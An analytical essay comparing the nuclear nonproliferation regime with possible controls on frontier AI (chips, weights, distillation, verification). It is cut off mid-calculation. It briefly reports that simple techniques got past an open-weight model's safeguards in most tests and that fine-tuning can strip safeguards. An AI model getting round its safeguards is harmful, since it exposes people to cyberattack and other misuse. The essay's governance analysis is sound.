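# AI nonproliferation and the cyber balance of power, compared with nuclear treaties

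## How the nuclear nonproliferation regime works

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep more states, and any armed group, from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its central treaty is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Inspections, export rules, alliances and sanctions supplement the treaty, and political scientists call the whole arrangement a regime. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than most forecasters of the early 1960s expected.

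In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison urged Washington and Beijing to begin talks that might lead to a similar agency, though they thought the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were at least as significant as the similarities. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, was more doubtful in a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk. He argued that the IAEA can do its job because people know what a safe reactor is and which activities lead towards a bomb, while nobody had agreed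 on what safe AI is or which activities lead towards dangerous AI.

The nuclear regime is really several arrangements with different jobs, so an AI counterpart might manage one of them and fail at another.

### What the treaty requires

The treaty text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles. Its design depends on Article IX, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia took), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. India, which first tested in 1974, could therefore join only by giving up its nuclear weapons, and it has stayed outside the treaty, as have Israel and Pakistan.

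Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. This wording leaves two important gaps. One nuclear-weapon state may still help another improve its designs, because the ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. Article II also does not forbid a state to learn how bombs work or to produce the material that goes into them.

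Article III addresses that second gap through inspections. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, wherever it is. The article does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but it bars every party, including them, from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material.

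In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Article V even promised cheap access to "peaceful" nuclear explosions for large engineering works, an idea that never caught on. This sharing creates a problem for the treaty because nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for use in a bomb. Robichaud pointed out that a state can meet all its obligations and still be very close to having a weapon.

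Article VI commits all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or numerical targets.

Any party may leave the treaty under Article X if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The same article gave the treaty an initial term of twenty-five years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

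### The institutions around the treaty

Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence because it was more a signal than a barrier. France, China and several states with active weapons programmes did not join at first. The treaty initially had little effective verification, and governments strengthened it mostly after shocks.

India's 1974 test was the largest of these. India called the device a peaceful explosive, and the test showed that a country aligned with neither superpower could build one. In response, exporting states drew up a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and they formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls (national rules that forbid transfers to foreigners or require a license for them). The United States reaffirmed its promises to defend allies that went without nuclear weapons, and the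 Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. Robichaud writes that the treaty's membership had risen from 46 to 91 by its second conference in 1975.

The next shock was the discovery of a covert Iraqi weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA also found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. Under a basic safeguards agreement, the state itself declares which materials and facilities inspectors should see, and all three cases showed that a state could leave some out. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and faster access. It applies only in states that accept it, and by Robichaud's count about 140 had done so by 2023.

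Inspections are backed by sanctions and sometimes by force. The Security Council authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Robichaud suspects that a norm against proliferation has mattered more than inspections, sanctions or force. Nuclear weapons have little value for most governments, and regional treaties let them demonstrate this to their neighbours. The first such treaty to cover a populated region, the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, eventually included all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean.

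### Limiting the arsenals that already exist

Arms limitation agreements set ceilings on the weapons that nuclear-armed states may keep or deploy, which nonproliferation measures do not. Almost all of these agreements have been between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Their agreements of 1972 and 1979 limited the growth in missile launchers, and a 1987 treaty eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. START in 1991 and New START in 2010 reduced their arsenals.

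Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and to limit the superpowers' own arsenals share an origin. Kissinger and Allison describe the superpowers as duopolists who feared each other and both stood to lose if many more states got the bomb, so they cooperated on the NPT in the middle of the Cold War. The number of nuclear states stayed low, but the superpowers' combined arsenals passed 60,000 weapons at their height.

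Arms limitation, unlike nonproliferation, also required a balance of power that both sides could measure. A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no state can expect to dominate the others. In the nuclear case it rested on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a surprise attack. Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles and expects a surprise attack to destroy 900 of them. If the remaining 100 are enough to devastate the attacker, the attacker has no reason to strike. But if the attacker builds defences that can stop 100 missiles, the threat of retaliation disappears, and in a crisis both sides have reason to strike early. This is why the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

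The real estimates were rougher but had the same form. In 1962 US intelligence judged that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans. Kissinger and Allison stress that these weapons were physical objects each side could count, and that constraints emerged where each side could check the other's actions. A government could accept a limit on its weapons because it knew roughly what it would have left.

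### Forecasts and results

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, observed that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have a nuclear capability by the 1970s. His warning drew on a secret Pentagon study, which named eight countries that might gain that capability in the following decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

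Four of the eight did build nuclear weapons, though not all by the study's date of 1973, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, also built them. The five that still have nuclear weapons and the four that already had them in 1963 make up today's nine nuclear-armed states. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists these as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Pessimism had revived after India's test, when the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to follow. Since then, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built nuclear weapons.

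The regime has clearly failed at times. North Korea was a party to the treaty while it worked towards a weapon, and Pakistan's A.Q. Khan ran an illicit network that evaded export controls. But some states have given up nuclear weapons. South Africa gave up its own weapons, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil in return for economic and security assistance. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine has made such a deal hard to recommend to other states. Iraq, Libya and Syria ran illicit programmes, but none of them obtained a bomb.

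The gap between the 25 nuclear states forecast and the nine that exist overstates the treaty's effect, because the forecasters wrongly assumed that any state able to build the bomb would build it. About a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on, and most decided that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Robichaud seems right that treaties, security guarantees and sanctions influenced that decision by making a bomb slower, more expensive and riskier to build, and less useful to own. They could not stop a government willing to accept almost any expense or risk. The same pressures would have much more to overcome with a technology that nearly every government wants.

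### The regime in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally for a year, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had not formally answered by that date. President Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty. Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Moscow would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did. Even so, for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

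A replacement would be harder to negotiate than the original because there are now three large nuclear powers. China has never joined an agreement to limit strategic arms, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026). SIPRI puts China's arsenal at about 620 warheads and calls it the world's fastest-growing, but even 1,000 warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile. Beijing therefore says that the other two should cut first, while US officials want any new deal to address China's growth. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can adapt the superpower model to three "peers". Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*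 (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, mentions no timetable and no plan for arms control talks.

Parties to the NPT hold a review conference about every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that a main obstacle this time was a line declaring that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The US delegation insisted on the line, but Iran refused it and objected that the text no longer condemned the US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

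The same reporters found that the five nuclear-weapon states, who agreed on little else, had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that early wording on human control over nuclear weapons also disappeared. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) criticizes the conference for failing to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons at all.

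A failed conference changes no state's legal obligations, and the failures of 2015 and 2022 did not lead to a wave of withdrawals. Withdrawal by Iran would be more serious. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that members of Iran's parliament were debating it in mid-November. Ten days later, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026), from the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, cited an Iranian deputy, Azizi, as saying that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision by the country's leadership. So far, though, the collapse has mostly been in arms limitation, and the number of nuclear-armed states is still nine.

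### The parts that an AI regime would need

Five parts of the nuclear regime do most of the work against the bomb's spread:

- A controllable item. The knowledge of how to build a bomb escaped early, so governments control fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction.
- Verification, which is the IAEA's task.
- Supplier controls, which work best while few countries can make the equipment.
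- Enforcement, from sanctions to air strikes, against states that cheat.
- A bargain that makes states join: civilian technology, often an ally's protection, and the promise of disarmament.

The parts of the regime depend on one another. Inspectors need an item they can measure, and sanctions require evidence from inspectors or spies. Without the bargain, most states would have no reason to let inspectors in. Rival powers that also wanted to cap what they themselves hold would need the measurable balance described above.

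In the case of AI, such a regime would apply to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Making one takes chips, data and algorithms. The developer starts with a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and feeds it an enormous quantity of text and other data. The network predicts what comes next, and a training algorithm slightly adjusts each number in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months, and the processing power they supply is called compute. The developer then has the model attempt tasks and adjusts the numbers according to how well it did. The final numbers are called the model weights. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips, which compute the answer to each request piece by piece. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than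 training did, but a service with millions of users fills data centres.

Robichaud put the cost of building a leading model in 2023 at hundreds of millions of dollars, and thought compute was the likeliest choke point because observers can locate large clusters of chips. Copying a model is easier because its weights are a computer file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without the training data or a new training run. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone may download such an open-weight model. Others guard their weights, but a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs fissile material, and therefore an industrial plant or a supplier willing to break the rules, while someone who steals weights needs chips, which companies buy and rent every day for ordinary business.

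## What there is to control: fissile material, chips and model weights

Governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material because it is scarce, physical, slow to make and indispensable. Uranium ore is fairly common, but less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent. To raise the share, a plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which separate the uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. A single centrifuge barely changes the mixture, so plants connect thousands of them. The alternative is plutonium, which forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and must then be extracted from the spent fuel in a shielded chemical plant. Either route takes years for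 a state that starts from nothing.

Every bomb design needs one of these materials. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that the materials also have unique, measurable signatures, so a routine inspection can expose a secret programme from a tiny trace.

Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and A.Q. Khan brought Pakistan centrifuge designs he had copied while working in the Netherlands. Both countries still had to build the plants to produce fissile material.

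### How the inputs to AI compare

The table compares fissile material with each input to AI, including skilled people, on the same four properties.

| Input | Scarce? | Physical? | Slow to make? | Indispensable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes: few states can produce it | Yes, with detectable traces | Yes: years, counting the plant | Yes |
| Chips | Partly: demand exceeds supply, but factories ship millions a year | Yes, but with no radiation to detect | Yes: a new factory takes years | Yes, but a given task needs fewer each year |
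| Model weights | Only while the developer keeps them secret | No | Slow to train, quick to copy | Yes, but another model's weights may do |
| Algorithms | Rarely: many are public and secrets leak | No | Slow to discover, quick to copy | Yes, but alternatives often exist |
| Data | Ordinary text no, expert work yes | No | Slow only where experts must write it | Yes, but another model's answers can replace some of it |
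| Skilled people | Yes | Yes, but they can change employer or country | Yes: years of training | Yes, so far |

Chips come closest to fissile material, largely because so few companies can make the best ones. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the supply chain. Nvidia dominates chip design, and TSMC, in Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines from ASML, in the Netherlands, to print the circuit patterns onto silicon. A government that can influence these three companies can influence who gets advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues (2024), as reported in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), similarly argued that chips give governments leverage that data and algorithms do not, because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain.

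Chips resemble fissile material only up to a point, as Sastry and colleagues also acknowledged. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find. They also have a huge civilian market. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts shipments of one family of AI chips, Broadcom's TPUs, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. A chip that gets past the controls this year will still work next year, when better algorithms will let its owner do more with it.

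Model weights are as scarce as any nuclear material while a developer keeps them secret, but one publication or theft can end that scarcity permanently. Klyman and Piliero observe in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that very little can stop a model's spread once its developer releases it openly. Users can also cheaply remove its safeguards through fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples.

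Secrecy offers only modest protection for algorithms. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even if AI developers adopted the security of Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, key ideas would leak at a similar rate and rival teams would stay close behind.

### Many uses, and the line between them

Horowitz and Kahn mention the chip supply chain only to argue that controlling it is not enough. They think nuclear nonproliferation is the wrong model for AI because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, has no input that governments can reliably withhold, and gains strategic value gradually.

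Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy and that nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use is the bomb. AI is not itself a weapon, though armed forces may build it into weapons. Horowitz and Kahn expect its most common uses to be commercial or in military work such as decision support. They concede that a model might help an unskilled person towards a weapon of mass destruction. But they write that having more physics PhDs also makes such weapons easier for a country to acquire, and governments do not regulate advanced degrees as they do weapons.

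The comparison with PhDs is weak, because a doctorate takes years and produces one physicist, who may refuse to help, while one released model can assist any number of people at once. The general point is much stronger. Restricting highly enriched uranium inconveniences very few people, whereas restricting AI chips also affects banks, hospitals and anyone else who wants to use AI for ordinary work.

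Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a "hard line" between peaceful and military use. They say a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so an agreement can permit the reactors and ban those two activities. They find no such line in AI, because a system that helps scientists synthesise new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

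The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes the nuclear half of this contrast. She writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises have centred on disagreements about where the threshold lies, and that states settled such thresholds through long political, legal and technical negotiation. The physics of enrichment supports this. Uranium enriched to 4 per cent has already undergone about two-thirds of the separation work needed to reach 90 per cent, so nothing in the process marks the point at which fuel production becomes bomb production. Diplomats set the 3.67 per cent cap on Iran's enrichment by negotiation in 2015.

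Nuclear negotiators could base limits on uranium enrichment, which inspectors can measure and which corresponds fairly well to how close the material is to use in a bomb. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the amount of compute used to train a model, but this measures the effort behind the model and only roughly indicates what it can do. Negotiators could set a limit on training compute, but they would have to keep lowering it as developers learned to get more from the same compute.

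### Withholding the inputs

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They argue that chips fail this test because reports of large-scale smuggling show that even tight controls can be evaded, and because the dominance of a few firms is temporary. Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, and expertise slightly below the leading edge is already spreading quickly. Better algorithms can also make up for fewer chips.

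Kissinger and Allison argue in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that a rival has trouble observing even the deployment of AI, because AI is digital and its main advances happen in people's minds and in laboratories.

Chip production has not dispersed as fast as Horowitz and Kahn's argument might suggest. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises other Epoch research which found that China was more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply. So the cartel does exist for now, although its controls are imperfect.

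Chip controls mainly limit how much AI a country can run and develop. A country with fewer advanced chips can run fewer copies of a model and fewer experiments on the next one. This matters a great deal to a government that wants AI throughout its economy and armed forces, but much less to a group that wants one capable model for one purpose. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that states have less reason to stockpile controlled chips if open models close behind the leading ones are good enough for most business, military and criminal uses.

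### Degrees and thresholds

A state either has nuclear weapons or it does not, and even an old, crude bomb transforms its position. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, whose value depends on how well they perform. They concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be an exception and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

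Lesser capabilities can behave like thresholds too. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time completes the attack about 3 per cent of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). At 95 per cent a step, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. A gradual improvement in skill would therefore turn a tool that is useless to an attacker into a useful one. Real attackers can retry failed steps, which makes the change less abrupt but doesn't eliminate the jump.

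In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe the company's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in spring 2026, as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, the same researchers found strong capabilities of this kind in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in reporting such findings, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

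This supports part of the threshold argument and undermines the rest. The new cyber capability arrived fairly suddenly, so denying it to others was worth something for a time. But it spread from one company to anyone with enough chips in less than half a year, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, and only nine states have nuclear weapons eight decades later.

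### Private developers and the pace of diplomacy

Governments led the development of nuclear technology, while companies lead in AI. Kissinger and Allison worried that firms locked in competition would give too little weight to national interests. Klyman and Piliero cite a count for 2023 in which firms built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. A treaty on AI would therefore bind states that own very few of the things it covers, and each state would have to control its own companies. That is difficult but not new, since nuclear export rules also apply to private suppliers, who obey them because national law requires it.

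The speed of AI development may be the worse problem. Kissinger and Allison note that arms control developed over decades, and they wanted restraints on AI before states built it into their security systems. The IAEA was founded twelve years after Hiroshima, and the NPT took effect thirteen years after that. An AI treaty that took as long would regulate models that were no longer in use.

Röhrlich's account is somewhat reassuring. The future looked just as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order, and several thought that nuclear weapons would spread whatever they did. They adopted the instruments that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones, and on the whole these worked better than the pessimists had expected.

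### How close an analogy has to be

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Most of the differences above recur in them. Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even without close similarity, because researchers use it for more than copying institutions. They also draw on it for concepts, such as deterrence, that help describe how AI rivalry differs from nuclear rivalry, for evidence that governments have seriously considered radical ideas, and for examples of failure.

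The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. According to one of the studies, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals will probably see the same motive in any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This lesson applies whether or not chips resemble uranium.

Hatz's method probably favours this conclusion. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or that made no recommendations for AI, so she was least likely to count people who would dismiss the comparison in a few pages. Her argument still holds, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, is useful to anyone about to propose it.

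### How far behind the open models are

How long any control on AI could last depends on how quickly others catch up. Open-weight models give the best public measure of this.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until a new open release resets it, so Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November.

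Most other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for the first part of 2026. An earlier analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to public questions. Raschka's three-month estimate may therefore understate the gap, and it also leaves out whatever the leading companies have built but not released.

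Open-weight models seem to trail closed ones by more in cyber skills than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI later tested models against simulated computer networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three of them as an Anthropic model from June, and neither completed the hardest one (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same while the capability available to everyone has risen.

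No restriction on cyber-capable models will keep the capability out of hostile hands for long, as Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He concludes from advances in open-weight models that such restrictions no longer make sense, which goes too far if defenders can make good use of a delay of four to seven months.

### Distillation

Capability can also spread without anyone stealing or publishing weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The second model picks up much of the skill in those answers, and its developer avoids part of the expense of developing that skill from scratch. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can distill a company's model through ordinary paid accounts, while the weights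 stay on the company's servers.

Every answer a company sells from an AI model is possible training data for another model. Nuclear power has no equivalent, because a utility can sell electricity from a reactor without handing over any plutonium. The AI company can ban customers who ask suspicious questions in bulk, but a careful customer will try to look like many ordinary ones.

Observers disagree about how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) writes that in the autumn of 2026 three US security agencies took action against distillation, Anthropic renewed its accusations and OpenAI published its first report on countermeasures. Some observers then attributed a quiet spell among Chinese developers to these defences. 佘 presents Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in late October, as a counterexample, and notes that Moonshot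 attributes the performance of its predecessor, Kimi K3, to original work on the model's architecture.

One release cannot settle the matter, since a developer could have collected answers before the defences tightened, and a model with an original architecture could still have been trained on borrowed data. Both sides seem to accept that distillation helps a follower more than a leader. The developer still needs chips to train and run the second model. Distillation is best seen as a way to get more from the chips a developer has, which weakens chip controls without making them irrelevant.

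### What denial buys

Even if no new model ever leaked, the price of using AI of a given capability would keep falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. It fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of answering PhD-level science exam questions with 75 per cent accuracy fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

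At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 to do with AI today will cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. But estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research by Erol and colleagues which found that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows over time, from 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a level of performance to 4.7-fold two years later. The table applies several of these rates to the same task, holding each one constant for simplicity.

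| Yearly fall in cost | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $10,000 | $3,100 | $960 |
| 4.7-fold | $10,000 | $2,130 | $450 |
| 13-fold | $10,000 | $770 | $59 |
| 24.5-fold | $10,000 | $410 | $17 |

Controls might leave a group able to afford only $1,000 worth of AI for the task, a tenth of what it needs. The group then has to wait about 11 months if the cost of the task falls 13-fold a year, or about two years if it falls 3.23-fold. The controls only delay the group. Waiting does not help bomb-makers in this way. Better designs have reduced the fissile material that a bomb needs, but there is a physical minimum, and a state that cannot obtain enough this year will need roughly the same amount next year.

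These are open-market prices, and someone under sanctions may pay more. Part of the decline also reflects competition, because companies can charge a premium for a new capability until others match it. But the hardware needed to run a model of a given capability is also shrinking. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year, so controls on data centres cannot stop people from running AI as capable as last year's best.

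Falling prices do not close the gap between rivals, because a country with ten times as many chips still gets ten times the use from them. Chip controls are therefore better suited to preserving a lead than to preventing proliferation. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that export controls provide a window of time, and that their value depends on how that time is used. Fasano and colleagues report that in the months before GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If a vendor fixes a flaw in that window and users install the fix, attackers cannot exploit that flaw when they get their own model.

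## Verification: what inspectors can count

States will accept a limit on AI only if they can check that their rivals are keeping it. For nuclear material, that check is mostly bookkeeping. The IAEA asks each state to report what it has, measures the material, and compares the two. Chips are the part of AI that inspectors could most easily check the same way.

### How the IAEA keeps its books

Under the kind of safeguards agreement that the NPT requires, a state first declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. The IAEA divides those places into accounting zones. The plant operator measures everything that enters or leaves a zone and, roughly once a year, takes stock of what is inside. Inspectors then check the operator's list. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation from the outside and send small samples to a laboratory. In its safeguards glossary (2022), the IAEA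 gives the sum they are trying to balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and ends with 545 kg, the books show 550 kg and 5 kg is unaccounted for.

Inspectors judge such a gap against the significant quantity, the amount of material from which the IAEA assumes a state could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA defines as at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing. Critics think they are far too high, and *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* would cut them by a factor of about eight, to 1 kg for plutonium. But the official figures have been stable. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted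 in Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025), traces the 25 kg figure to the agency's first glossary in 1980.

The agency also estimates how quickly a state could turn diverted material into bomb parts. The estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors need to visit more often when the material could be converted faster.

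The sum works perfectly for separate items. A store of fuel assemblies should have nothing unaccounted for, and any other result means that someone has made a mistake or taken something. It works less well for powders, liquids and other bulk material, because every measurement has some error and a little material stays behind in the pipes. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel, roughly what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to do, with a measurement error of 0.3 per cent. The error is 24 kg, or three significant quantities. The plant could easily report 24 kg missing when nothing had been taken, so a state could remove enough for a bomb without producing an unusual figure. Operators can do the sum more often, which reduces the error each time, but then a state can take a small amount in each period.

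The IAEA therefore also watches the material between counts. Inspectors seal containers and doors so they can tell whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras where material moves. They check the building against its plans. At a reactor that runs for 18 months between refuellings, they may leave the fuel in the core under seal and count it only when the operator next opens the core. A state that wants to cheat can still try to substitute dummy fuel assemblies or borrow material from another site for the day of the inspection.

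None of this helps inspectors find sites that a state never declared, and Iraq hid its programme at such sites. States that accept the Additional Protocol also report on their uranium mines and some of their radioactive waste, and they let inspectors visit places where they have declared no nuclear material. The IAEA concludes that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only for states that have accepted the protocol, and even then it promises "credible" rather than absolute assurance.

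Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well nuclear verification systems have worked. The strongest ones, including safeguards with the Additional Protocol, have no known major failures, while their weaker predecessors repeatedly missed secret facilities. This record is encouraging but limited, since only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations under the strong systems. The IAEA also has no spies or spy satellites of its own, so it often relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

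### How many chips make a significant quantity

Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium because they come in separate pieces, so there is no measurement error to dispute. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can count the chips in a rack exactly, and none should be missing. The owner could still report working chips as broken and sell them, so inspectors would also have to watch the scrapping.

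What they would lack is a fixed idea of how many missing chips matter. One way to find a number is to start from a training run that a treaty might forbid. Take a run of 10^26 operations, the size above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made developers report to the government. The H100, a Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of compute, can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that each achieves 40 per cent of this. The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. It needs

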